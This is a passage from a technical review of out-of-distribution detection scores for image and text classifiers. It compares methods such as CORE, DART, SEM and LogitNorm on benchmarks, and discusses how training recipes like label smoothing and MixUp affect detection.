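where m and s are the mean and standard deviation over familiar training images. If E has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, and C has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the cat scores about 1 and the fox about −4. On ImageNet, about 13 training images per class were enough to estimate the typical directions.

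CORE had an average AUROC of 84.9% across five networks, compared with 80.6% for the energy score. The results for near-OOD images are more mixed:

| Network and training data | Unfamiliar images | Energy score | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B, ImageNet | SSB-hard | 79.1% | 83.1% |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | NINCO | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 82.8% | 92.6% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 79.2% | 77.4% |
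| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 80.3% | 79.3% |

On the CIFAR-100 network, CORE improved the overall average by 1.8 points, but all of that gain came from far-OOD images such as house numbers and textures. *CORE* attributes the weak result on CIFAR-10 to very similar classes having remainders that point in the same direction. The signal was also generally weaker on the two CIFAR-100 networks, where the average cosine was only about 0.05 higher for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, compared with 0.33 higher on Swin-B.

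The remainder has no effect on the predicted class's logit, but it can affect the others, because their weight vectors usually point partly along it. The paper's description of the remainder as invisible to logit-based scores is therefore too strong. ViT-B/16 has 768 penultimate activations and 1,000 logits, so the activations can generally be recovered exactly from the logits. CORE still raised the AUROC on that network from 79.3% to 84.3%. Since the last layer preserves the evidence, the energy score must lose some of it by reducing the 1,000 logits to one number. ResNet-50, by contrast, has 2,048 activations and 1,000 logits, so its activations can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit.

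### Are the scores answering the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue more broadly that no adjustment to the score can fix the problem, because a classifier learns to choose among known labels, not to recognise a different distribution. Their examples are the dogs mistaken for cats, the photographs with several correct labels and the striped textures described earlier.

Li and colleagues also tried to measure how much of the evidence is missing and how much is present but unused. For several ImageNet networks, they trained a linear classifier to separate the penultimate activations of familiar images from those of a particular unfamiliar dataset. They call this classifier an oracle because a real detector would not have those unfamiliar examples. The oracle still made errors on harder datasets, and they call the gap between its AUROC and a perfect score irreducible.

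Much of the evidence that an input was unfamiliar was present in the activations but hard to pick out. Keeping only the directions in activation space that best revealed a given unfamiliar dataset raised the AUROC of a Mahalanobis detector by more than ten points on average. But the best directions for one dataset worked poorly for others. On one vision transformer, the directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

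A simple probability argument explains why this is hard to avoid. By Bayes' rule, how likely an input is to be unfamiliar depends on the ratio

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

and familiar data give information only about the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar inputs that follow a normal distribution centred at 0 and unfamiliar ones centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The points 3 and −3 are equally improbable as familiar inputs. But the logarithm of the ratio is 2x − 2, which is 4 at the first point and −8 at the second, so 3 is probably unfamiliar and −3 almost certainly isn't, if both kinds of input are equally common. A detector that knows the familiar density exactly, and nothing else, has an AUROC of 85.5%. Simply treating larger values of x as less familiar gives 92.1%.

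The same argument applies to methods that measure disagreement among plausible networks. With more training data, the plausible networks become more alike and their disagreement shrinks, although unfamiliar inputs are as common as before. Li and colleagues saw this in a small classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, one of these methods became worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, approaching the performance of a single network.

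Adding a class for unfamiliar images helps only if its training examples are representative. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of unfamiliar images. The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes.

### How much of the criticism holds

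A score that doesn't directly measure whether an input is out-of-distribution can still help detect it if the two are correlated. SCALE's near-OOD result on the ImageNet benchmark was well above chance, though far from perfect. The strength of the correlation depends partly on what the classifier had to learn. A network that separates a hundred breeds of dog needs much more detailed features than one that only separates cats from trucks.

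Li and colleagues accept that training on many classes generally improves detection. For the largest model they tested, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's shortfall on ImageNet-OOD was just over 5%, so the activations contained almost all the evidence needed for that test. They still object that the best of six existing detectors did much worse than the oracle on every model, because none of them could identify which directions mattered. CORE partly addresses this objection by finding a useful direction from familiar images alone, but it does not do so for the CIFAR-100 network's near-OOD images.

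"Irreducible" also overstates what the oracle shows. The oracle is a linear classifier, so it can only draw a flat boundary between the two groups of activations, and a curved boundary might separate images that a flat one can't. The oracle's shortfall is evidence that the groups overlap, but some of that shortfall could come from using a linear classifier.

The probability argument applies to any detector built only from familiar data, even one that models the density perfectly, so it gives no particular reason to abandon classifiers. It does mean that every such detector relies on an assumption about what unfamiliar inputs will look like, and that a good result on one set of novel images may not carry over to another. Li and colleagues recommend estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, but they acknowledge that representative examples of that distribution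 are often unavailable, as in autonomous driving.

Errors in the test data also cause some apparent failures on near-OOD images. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark that included one of the classifier's training classes among the unfamiliar images. Removing that class raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. The paper presents this finding as a complement to the criticism by Li and colleagues, not a refutation. Still, the finding is a reason to check the test data before attributing a low AUROC to the classifier.

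### Is it wrong to reject a dog in the fog?

Researchers agree that accepting an unknown class is an error, but they disagree about whether rejecting a known class in unfamiliar conditions is also an error. Zhang and colleagues object to such rejections because systems usually withhold their answer when a detector rejects an input, so an oversensitive detector can block correct answers from a classifier that copes well with new conditions. Li and colleagues point out that engineers design and train networks to give the same outputs when lighting or position changes, so those outputs are poorly suited to detecting such changes.

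Park, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* that whether a detector should flag an input close to the training data depends on the application. If an X-ray image is unusually bright, a hospital may want an alert so that staff can correct the machine's settings. An online image classifier has to handle pictures from uncontrolled sources, and if its mistakes do little harm, it may be better to let it classify such images.

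*Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* proposes judging detectors by whether they discard wrong predictions. By that standard, a detector should keep the prediction for a photo of a dog in fog if the classifier still recognises the dog, and discard it otherwise.

### Full-spectrum detection

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) introduced full-spectrum detection, which counts all such rejections as errors. In one of its three benchmarks, a network learns handwritten digits from MNIST. The familiar test images are 10,000 more MNIST digits and 35,330 digits in other styles, mostly photographs of house numbers. The table gives AUROCs for the ordinary test, then for the full-spectrum test.

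| Unfamiliar images | MSP | Energy score | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters (notMNIST) | 88.8% → 32.5% | 99.7% → 25.5% | 99.5% → 96.7% |
| Clothing | 99.4% → 39.7% | 99.9% → 37.6% | 95.0% → 80.2% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 98.7% → 52.2% | 99.9% → 51.0% | 94.2% → 69.3% |

About 78% of the familiar images in the full-spectrum test had a new style. The energy score's two results on letters imply that it ranked a digit in a new style above a letter less than 5% of the time. The letters share MNIST's plain background, and the score evidently depended more on the background than on whether the image showed a digit.

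Yang and colleagues confirmed that style alone could solve the ordinary test. Their score used only the means and standard deviations of the values in the network's first layer, which mainly reflect contrast and texture, and modelled how these were distributed in the training data. It averaged at least 99.8% on the ordinary test, higher than any of the standard detectors. A near-perfect result on MNIST therefore doesn't prove that a detector can recognise new classes.

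Their own score, SEM, tries to remove the effect of style:

S(x) = log p(features) − log p(style)

SEM's first term measures how typical the penultimate activations are, and its second measures how typical the style is. If content and style were independent, the first probability would be the product of a content part and a style part, and the subtraction would leave only the content. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to improve the style estimate, so SEM is not strictly post-hoc. It did much better than MSP and the energy score on the full-spectrum test. On the ordinary test, where style was a helpful clue, it did worse than either of them on clothing and photographs.

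Another benchmark trains a COVID-19 classifier on chest X-rays from one source and uses X-rays from two other sources as familiar images in new conditions. Its near-OOD images are CT scans and bone X-rays. MSP had an average AUROC of 21.7%, which means it usually gave near-OOD images higher scores than chest X-rays. The energy score averaged 45.5% and SEM 97.2%.

Zhang and colleagues' full-spectrum tests include corrupted photographs and artistic renditions of ImageNet classes among the familiar images. In these tests, the near-OOD AUROC of most methods on ImageNet-1K fell by more than ten points. The table gives the ordinary result, then the full-spectrum one. The SHE score compares an image's activations with a stored pattern for its predicted class.

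| Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0% → 60.8% | 85.2% → 72.3% |
| GradNorm | 73.0% → 62.7% | 90.3% → 83.5% |
| SHE | 73.8% → 61.2% | 90.9% → 83.0% |

These averages include the ordinary familiar images, so the results for familiar images in new conditions alone must be even lower. If such images made up half of the familiar set, MSP's near-OOD AUROC on them would be 45.6%, below chance. MSP was the best of these three scores for near-OOD images on the ordinary test but the worst on the full-spectrum test. MOS, a method that trains the network with classes sorted into larger groups, had the smallest drop in near-OOD AUROC, from 72.9% to 66.2%.

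The classifier's accuracy also fell in the new conditions, from 76.2% on ordinary ImageNet images to 54.4% on the full-spectrum set of familiar images. To do well on the benchmark, a detector must therefore accept some images that the classifier gets wrong. A low full-spectrum AUROC shows that a score detects new classes poorly when conditions vary, but some of the rejections of familiar images that lower the AUROC would have prevented classification mistakes.

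Later work has also tried to reduce sensitivity to style. In *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) also argue that existing detectors respond too much to changed conditions and too little to meaning. Their method adjusts text prompts that describe known and unknown content. They report improvements of 15.26% and 18.88% over earlier methods on two full-spectrum benchmarks.

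### Faces, reviews and X-rays

Artificial corruptions and drawings are abrupt changes, while many real ones are gradual. Park and colleagues studied three classifiers whose inputs drifted away from the training data along a single attribute:

- **Age.** A network learned to classify gender from the faces of 26-year-olds, then received faces of people aged from 25 down to 1.
- **Time.** A network learned to tell positive from negative book reviews written in 2005, then received reviews from each year up to 2014.
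- **Brightness.** A network learned to predict a patient's gender from X-rays of the hand, then received versions of such images with brightness set at between 0 and 4.5 times the original.

The possible labels stayed the same in all three cases. Here Park and colleagues wanted the detector to flag the change, so a high AUROC is good. MSP and ODIN detected the changes in age and brightness, but their AUROCs on the reviews were below 50%. The network was more confident about newer reviews than about those from the year it was trained on.

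Park and colleagues explain the difference by where the shifted inputs lie among the penultimate activations:

| Shift | Position of the shifted inputs | MSP and ODIN | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Between the two classes, near the training data | Detected | Missed |
| Time | Far from the class boundary and the training data | Missed | Detected |
| Brightness | Near the class boundary, far from the training data | Detected | Detected |

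MSP is low near the boundary between classes, so it detects a shift only if the inputs move towards that boundary. Younger faces moved towards it, perhaps because the features that distinguish adult men from women are less pronounced in children. Newer reviews moved away from it. They were also shorter and contained more adjectives, which may have made their sentiment more obvious. If so, the network's greater confidence may have been justified, even though it made MSP useless for detecting the drift.

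A company that monitors a classifier for gradual changes in its inputs can't assume that the classifier's confidence will fall as those inputs move away from the training data.

### When everything shifts together

Lee and colleagues applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and snow, to both familiar and unfamiliar images. Their classifier was a RegNet trained on ImageNet, and the table gives AUROCs averaged over five unfamiliar datasets.

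| Score | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.9% | 72.8% |
| MaxLogit | 86.4% | 75.7% |
| Energy score | 85.5% | 76.2% |
| ODIN | 81.9% | 80.0% |
| SCALE | 87.0% | 78.1% |
| DART | 96.1% | 89.1% |

This problem differs from full-spectrum detection. Lowering the scores of all corrupted images by the same amount would not change their ranking, so the falls in AUROC in this table mean that corruption also made the two groups harder to distinguish. ODIN had the lowest AUROC of the six on clean images but the second highest on corrupted ones.

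DART, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, learns from the incoming images while the system is in use. It doesn't need labels or training data, and it leaves the network's weights unchanged. It works on batches of images:

1. For the first batch, compute MSP and choose the threshold that best divides the scores into two groups. Average the features of each group to get a familiar prototype and an unfamiliar one.
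2. For each image in later batches, measure the distances d_F and d_U from its features to the familiar and unfamiliar prototypes, and compute the score 1 − d_F/(d_F + d_U).
3. Divide the batch into two groups using these scores, discard outliers, and move each prototype part of the way towards the new average of its group.
4. Repeat this for several layers of the network and average the scores, because different corruptions disrupt different layers.

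An image at distance 3 from the familiar prototype and 6 from the unfamiliar one scores 0.67, and reversing the distances gives 0.33. DART also checks the prototypes against MSP every few batches and swaps them if they seem to have changed places. Without this check, detection collapsed under some corruptions.

DART works because familiar and unfamiliar images in a batch remain separable along some direction in feature space, even though that direction changes with the conditions. The unlabelled batch contains unfamiliar examples, which partly avoids the problem that Li and colleagues describe. Using the batch also makes an image's DART score depend on earlier images, unlike its MSP or energy score.

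DART relies on the unfamiliar images in a stream being fairly similar to one another. Lee and colleagues argue that this is realistic, since a self-driving car might meet a new type of vehicle but not a medical scan. On a ResNet-50, DART's AUROC was 91% to 95% when each batch mixed two unfamiliar datasets, but only 68.1% when it mixed all five. When each batch combined clean images with noisy ones, DART's AUROC was 93.9%, compared with 67.4% for MSP and 76.8% for the energy score.

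In the main experiments, half the images in every batch were unfamiliar, a much higher share than most systems would receive. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that very unbalanced batches can destabilise the prototypes, but they report that DART remained reliable with only 1% unfamiliar images if it started from good prototypes. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, DART's average AUROC was 77.7%, below the 83.6% of OODD, another method that adapts during use.

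DART's high average on ImageNet also depends on the easier datasets. On corrupted images, its AUROC was at least 93% for Places, SUN, iNaturalist and Textures. For ImageNet-O, which *CORE* classifies as near-OOD, it was 66.6%, only about four points above MSP's.

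## How does the way a classifier was trained change the scores?

A post-hoc score is computed from the activations and logits that training produced, so the loss, the labels and any alterations to the training images can all affect it. For example, ReAct worked well on one ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and was almost useless on another with the same layers. For several years, many researchers expected more accurate classifiers to be better at detecting new classes.

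### Does a more accurate classifier detect novelty better?

The best-known evidence linking a classifier's accuracy to how well it detects new classes comes from Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*. They trained a small network on some of the classes in each of several image datasets and tested whether it could recognise the other classes as new. Across the datasets and three training methods, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95. Some of that probably reflects differences between the datasets, since handwritten digits are easy both to classify and to tell from other digits. But they also found a correlation across ImageNet classifiers of various designs, which was 0.88 for new classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for more distant ones. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99.

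In the next experiment, better training raised both the accuracy and the MaxLogit AUROC of a single network, with 20 TinyImageNet classes as the known ones and the other 180 as new. With basic training, accuracy was 64.3% and AUROC was 69.6%. Training for longer, with a better learning-rate schedule and stronger image alterations, raised these to 82.5% and 78.2%. Gradually increasing the learning rate at the start and adding label smoothing, which softens the training labels, raised them further to 84.2% and 83.0%.

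This cast doubt on some of the progress earlier papers reported. Their MSP baseline had an AUROC of 57.7% on the same test, but it came from networks trained for only 30 passes through the data. When Vaze and colleagues trained the best specialised method with the same improvements, its average AUROC was within 0.03 points of MaxLogit's.

One proposed explanation for the correlation between a classifier's accuracy and its ability to detect new classes is the length of the activation vector. A longer vector lowers the loss on a correctly classified image but raises it on a misclassified one. Training therefore lengthens the vectors of easy images and keeps those of uncertain images short. Images from new classes tend to be uncertain, so a stronger classifier should produce a wider gap in vector length between them and images from known classes.

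In *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) tested the idea on 525 ImageNet classifiers, mostly using MSP. For each classifier, they sorted thousands of new classes by the average confidence it gave them, and built 11 tests of increasing difficulty. The rank correlation between accuracy and average AUROC was 0.65, but among the most accurate fifth of the classifiers it was 0.34 to 0.43. In that group, how well MSP ranked a classifier's correct answers above its wrong ones was a better guide, with a correlation of 0.54 to 0.77.

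Galil and colleagues also compared pairs of networks that differed in only one aspect of training. Knowledge distillation, in which a network learns to reproduce another network's probabilities, helped most except on the easier tests, where pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet helped more. The larger version can include classes that the tests treat as new, a problem that Vaze and colleagues noticed with their vision transformer.

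### Fifty-six versions of one network

Both studies compared networks of different designs and sizes, so training may not have caused the differences they found. Krumpl and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing 56 ResNet-50s, all trained on ImageNet but each with a different training recipe. They tested 21 post-hoc detectors on each network, using eight unfamiliar datasets. They retuned the detectors' settings for each network, using validation images that included unfamiliar ones. The table shows AUROCs for some of the networks, averaged over all the detectors and datasets.

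| Training | Accuracy | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest adversarial training | 54.6% | 70.6% |
| Original ResNet-50 recipe | 76.2% | 89.1% |
| Supervised contrastive learning | 77.4% | 79.0% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 84.1% |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 89.7% |
| "A2" recipe from the timm library | 79.9% | 86.7% |
| "A1h" recipe from the timm library | 80.2% | 75.7% |
| TorchVision 2 recipe | 80.9% | 74.3% |

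AUROC tended to rise with accuracy up to the accuracy of the original recipe (rank correlation 0.38) and to fall slightly beyond it (−0.08). These coefficients cover every combination of network, detector and type of unfamiliar image, so they can be small even when a particular recipe lowers AUROC a lot. The most accurate network in the study, TorchVision 2, had a mean AUROC almost 15 points below that of the original recipe.

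The rise depends heavily on adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary ones. Krumpl and colleagues found no significant correlation within each group of networks trained with image alterations, self-supervised learning or improved recipes. Networks with nearly the same accuracy could also differ widely in AUROC. Supervised contrastive learning trains a network to give images of the same class similar features, while AugMix trains it on blends of altered copies of one image. Networks trained in these two ways differ by 0.3 points in accuracy and almost 11 in AUROC.

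With the newer recipes, SCALE and ReAct declined sharply as accuracy rose above the original level, while GEN barely declined and KL matching did not. SCALE still had the best mean rank across the 56 networks, at 5.15 out of 21, but its results varied widely. GRAM, which uses statistics of the activations throughout the network, had a mean rank of 6.54 and was more consistent, with an average AUROC 1.7 points lower than on the original network. ReAct, ASH and SCALE performed best or nearly best on the original network, which suggests that their designers had fitted them to it.

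Krumpl and colleagues also used an analysis of variance to estimate how much each factor contributed to the differences in AUROC. The type of unfamiliar image accounted for 34%. The pairing of network and detector accounted for 21%, more than the network alone (about 10%) and the detector alone (7%) combined. When they left out the near-OOD images, on which most detectors struggled, the pairing's share rose to about a third.

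The study mainly covers one architecture. A smaller check on four vision transformers gave similar results. Higher accuracy did not improve detection, and methods that edit activations did much worse than on ResNets. Four networks are too few to show how each training recipe affects transformers.

### How accuracy can help by itself

Krumpl and colleagues separated the familiar images that each network classified correctly from those it got wrong, then measured how well the detectors distinguished each group from unfamiliar images. These are the AUROCs for three detectors:

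| Detector | Correctly classified images | Misclassified images |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.72% | 67.70% |
| KNN | 89.13% | 83.96% |
| GRAM | 89.67% | 89.66% |

The overall AUROC is a weighted average of the two columns. If the classifier's accuracy is a, then

AUROC = a × AUROC(correct) + (1 − a) × AUROC(wrong)

With MSP's figures, an accuracy of 55% gives an AUROC of 80.4%, and 76% gives 85.2%. A more accurate classifier thus improves MSP's result simply by moving images from the misclassified group to the correctly classified one. Raising accuracy further, to 81%, adds only about one point, and a change in training that lowers the AUROC on either group by a few points can easily outweigh that gain. GRAM gains nothing from moving images between the groups because it does equally well on both.

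### Label smoothing and wrong labels

In ordinary training, the target probability for the correct class is 1. Softmax can reach 1 only if the correct logit is infinitely far above the others, so widening the gap always lowers the loss. Label smoothing takes a small share α of the target probability from the correct class and divides it equally among all K classes. The target is then 1 − α + α/K for the correct class and α/K for each of the others.

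The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match these targets. The gap between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the ideal gap is

ln[(1 − α + α/K) / (α/K)] = ln[1 + K(1 − α)/α]

With label smoothing at α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the target is 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for each of the others, so the ideal gap between their logits is ln 9001, or about 9.1. With ten classes, it is about 4.5. Smoothing therefore penalises a gap of 15 on a familiar image, even if the network classifies it correctly. Training includes no unfamiliar images, so their gaps may not shrink as much, and the gaps for familiar and unfamiliar images can end up closer together. The targets are also the same for every wrong class, which discourages the network from giving an image of a dog a higher logit for "cat" than for "truck".

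*Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) tested smoothing directly. It improved accuracy and calibration but made detection worse at every value of α, and larger values did more damage. One of the paper's explanations starts from the fact that the smoothed loss has two parts:

smoothed loss = (1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × loss against equal probabilities

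The second part of the label smoothing loss resembles a term used in training on auxiliary outliers, where it teaches a network to give equal probabilities to images from outside its classes. Label smoothing applies that term to images from the network's own classes, so it trains the network to treat them slightly like outliers.

The same paper also describes smoothing as distillation from a teacher that gives every class the same probability. This may help reconcile its results with the benefits of distillation that Galil and colleagues found, because a real teacher's probabilities, unlike a uniform teacher's, contain information about which classes look alike.

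Label smoothing may not always be harmful. Vaze and colleagues' TinyImageNet result improved when they added it, although they used only 20 known classes and accuracy rose as well. On their other five standard tests, accuracy was highest with no smoothing. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) reports that smoothing also strongly harmed the energy score's ability to detect classification mistakes, but it did not test the detection of unfamiliar images.

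Wrong labels in the training data can have a similar effect. If someone replaces 10% of the labels with classes drawn at random, the expected loss for each image equals the smoothed loss with α = 0.1. The results can still differ, because a large network may memorise individual wrong labels. According to Krumpl and colleagues' summary of *A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux et al., 2024), which studied this problem, networks with higher accuracy were much better at detection, but almost entirely because their detectors separated correctly classified images from unfamiliar ones. The detectors often confused misclassified familiar images with unfamiliar ones. On the original ResNet-50, by contrast, Krumpl and colleagues found that all 21 detectors beat chance even on misclassified images.

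### Blended images

MixUp trains a network on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions. For a blend of 70% dog and 30% car, the targets are 0.7 and 0.3, so the ideal gap between the two logits is ln(0.7/0.3), or only about 0.85. CutMix pastes a patch of one image onto another and splits the label between them in proportion to area. The TorchVision 2 recipe uses both, along with label smoothing, stronger image alterations and averaging the network's weights during training.

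Krumpl and colleagues compared these three networks with the original. The FPR95 figures are for iNaturalist's species photographs, and the activation vector lengths are relative to the original network's.

| Training | Mean activation length | FPR95, MaxLogit | FPR95, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| MixUp | 76% | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 48% | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 34% | 77.5% | 88.6% |

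The activations became shorter and less varied. Their total variance fell to 57% of the original with MixUp and 24% with TorchVision 2. The largest logits fell within a narrower range, and those of familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped more. This overlap makes MaxLogit worse at separating the two groups. Smaller logits alone would not, because shrinking every logit by the same factor leaves MaxLogit's ranking unchanged.

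ReAct's performance dropped even more because the newer recipes gradually changed the difference between familiar and unfamiliar activations that clipping relies on. On the TorchVision 2 network, ReAct did worse than the largest logit without clipping. The same change may explain why ReAct failed on the more accurate of the two ResNet-50s mentioned at the start.

Tests on other networks mostly gave similar results. *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) reports that MixUp reduced AUROC by 3.6 points for MSP, 15.3 for the energy score and 21.0 for ODIN. The feature-based KNN score gained 2.5 points, so the features still held useful information that the logit-based scores did not capture.

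The harm seems to depend on how the blends enter training. *RegMixup* (2022) adds them to ordinary training as a regularising term. It compared this method with plain training and MixUp in 12 tests, using two networks, each trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100. Compared with plain training, MixUp lowered the AUROC in 11 of the tests, while RegMixup raised it in all 12. With a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for SVHN's house numbers was 96.0% with plain training, 87.5% with MixUp and 96.7% with RegMixup. In the ImageNet study, RegMixup avoided most of MixUp's loss, but its mean AUROC of 88.1% was still about a point below the original recipe's.

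AugMix also blends images, but it uses copies of the same image, so the label does not need to change. Its good result in the ImageNet study suggests that blending labels may do more harm than blending images.

### Normalising the logits

The recipes above aim at accuracy, whereas logit normalisation, or LogitNorm, changes the loss to improve detection. It needs no unfamiliar images for training. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that larger logits keep lowering the ordinary training loss even after the network has found the right answer. If the first class is correct, logits of (2, 1, 0) give it a probability of 0.67. Doubling them to (4, 2, 0) raises the probability to 0.87 and lowers the loss, although the answer is the same.

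LogitNorm divides the logits by the length of their vector, ‖z‖, and by a small constant τ before computing the loss:

loss = −log [exp(z_y/(τ‖z‖)) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/(τ‖z‖))]

Here y is the correct class. The logit vectors (2, 1, 0) and (4, 2, 0) point in the same direction, so they now have the same loss. The network can reduce the loss only by changing the direction, which means changing the relative sizes of the logits. After training, the detector computes its scores from the logits without dividing them by the vector's length.

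Wei and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet with each loss and tested it on six unfamiliar datasets. The table gives the average FPR95 with ordinary training, then with LogitNorm.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 49.5% → 15.7% | 79.8% → 58.4% |
| ODIN | 40.3% → 13.0% | 70.7% → 58.1% |
| Energy score | 26.8% → 19.1% | 70.9% → 65.5% |
| GradNorm | 59.0% → 17.8% | 87.0% → 61.9% |

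On CIFAR-10, the energy score was the best of the four scores after ordinary training and the worst after LogitNorm. MSP was more than 20 points behind the energy score after ordinary training, but three points ahead after LogitNorm. LogitNorm with MSP also did better than Generalized ODIN, which had an FPR95 of 25.2% on the same test.

LogitNorm hardly changed accuracy, which was 95.1% on a ResNet-34, compared with 95.0% after ordinary training. But the probabilities became far too low. On CIFAR-10, the average difference between confidence and accuracy rose from 3% to 67%, so the network typically gave its answers a probability of less than 30% while getting about 95% of them right. Choosing a calibration temperature on held-out familiar images reduced the difference to 0.4%. Anyone who uses the probabilities directly would need this step.

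Vaze and colleagues treat the growth of activation vectors as useful because it is greater for known classes, which seems to conflict with Wei and colleagues' account of logit length. Both groups observed longer vectors for familiar images, but the relative difference in length matters. With ordinary training, the logit vector's average length was 12.8 for CIFAR-10 images and 10.9 for SVHN's house numbers. With LogitNorm, the lengths were 1.48 and 0.49, a ratio of about three to one. A simple penalty on length also shortened the vectors, but to nearly equal lengths of 1.90 and 1.74, and it raised MSP's FPR95 to 57.6%.

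It is less clear why LogitNorm produces such different lengths, since its loss ignores length. The separation must be a by-product of learning better directions. It is also unclear how far the benefit extends, because the tests cover only small images and none of the six unfamiliar datasets is a near-OOD set, such as CIFAR-100 for a CIFAR-10 network. For the CIFAR-100 network, MSP's FPR95 on Places365 improved by less than a percentage point.

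### Other training objectives

All the methods so far keep some form of cross-entropy. Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, compared it with three alternatives on OpenOOD's datasets, using a ResNet-18 and five training runs for each combination:

- **Prototype loss** learns a central point for each class and pulls the features of its images towards that point.
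- **Triplet loss** takes three images at a time and trains the network to place two from the same class closer together than two from different classes.
- **Average precision loss** trains each class's output to rank images of that class above all others.

The table gives AUROCs for near-OOD images, then far-OOD images.

| Training loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 88.2 / 91.0 | 80.9 / 80.5 | 83.5 / 91.2 |
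| Prototype | 87.9 / 91.3 | 80.0 / 79.9 | 80.8 / 89.7 |
| Average precision | 88.8 / 92.3 | 79.3 / 77.7 | 82.5 / 90.5 |
| Triplet | 88.9 / 92.3 | 77.0 / 80.5 | 74.4 / 84.7 |

Triplet and average precision loss had a small advantage on CIFAR-10, but cross-entropy was the most consistent as the number of classes grew. Triplet loss did poorly even at classification on ImageNet-200, with 68.1% accuracy compared with 86.7% for cross-entropy. Prototype loss had the highest accuracy on CIFAR-100, at 78.2% compared with 77.1% for cross-entropy, but its AUROCs there were slightly lower.

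Genç and colleagues point out that they compared pairs of losses and scores, not losses alone. The triplet network used the distance to the nearest training image, while the others used MSP or the entropy of the probabilities. The comparison supports cross-entropy as a sensible default for those simple scores, but it did not include MaxLogit, the energy score or any method that edits activations.

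## Do the scores carry over to language and vision-language models?

The classifiers discussed so far have a list of classes fixed at training. A language model chooses the next token from a large vocabulary, and some vision-language models compare an image with text descriptions the user supplies. Both compute logits, so one can calculate MSP, MaxLogit or the energy score for them, but a low score may have a different cause than in a fixed-class classifier.

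### Requests a dialogue system cannot handle

Text classifiers with fixed classes are the closest to image classifiers, and the 2016 tests of MSP already included several. Voice assistants use such classifiers to sort each request into an "intent", such as setting an alarm or checking the weather. The assistant should also detect requests that fit none of its intents.

For *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (Gangal, Arora and colleagues, 2019), annotators read examples of an assistant's 12 intents and wrote about 4,600 requests that fit none of them, such as "fix a pot of coffee". Other annotators checked these requests. Gangal and colleagues also ran the more usual test of holding out some intents from an existing dataset. The table gives AUROCs for small recurrent networks typical of the time.

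| Score | Newly written requests | Held-out intents |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 70.8% | 93.5% |
| MSP with a temperature of 1,000 | 76.9% | 94.3% |
| Distance from the class shares | 95.8% | 94.5% |
| Likelihood of the request | 95.4% | 81.7% |
| Likelihood ratio | 96.4% | 92.7% |

The third score corrects for uneven classes. Suppose 90% of the training requests are about the weather and 10% are about alarms. Faced with an unfamiliar request, a classifier may fall back on these shares, as the networks that Kang and colleagues studied tended to do, and give "weather" a probability of 0.9. A genuine alarm request might get 0.8 for "alarm" and 0.2 for "weather", so MSP ranks it below the unfamiliar one. The corrected score measures how far the probabilities are from each class's share rᵢ of the training data:

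S(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/rᵢ)

This gives 0 for the unfamiliar request and 1.36 for the alarm request. When Gangal and colleagues measured the distance from equal shares instead, the AUROC on the newly written requests was only 76.9%. The classes in the held-out test were nearly equal in size, so the correction made almost no difference there.

The likelihood scores come from a language model trained on the known requests, not from the classifier. This model computes how probable the new request's wording is. The ratio divides that probability by the probability under a second model, trained on the same requests with about half the words replaced at random. The division is meant to remove the effect of surface features that survive the replacement. Gangal and colleagues write that the ratio always beat the plain likelihood. However, with the simpler language model, the ratio had a slightly lower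 AUROC than the plain likelihood on the newly written requests for two of their three ways of choosing replacement words.

MSP scored about 12 points higher than the plain likelihood on held-out intents, but about 25 points lower on newly written requests. Held-out intents come from the same collection as the known ones, so their wording is probably a weaker clue that they are out of distribution.

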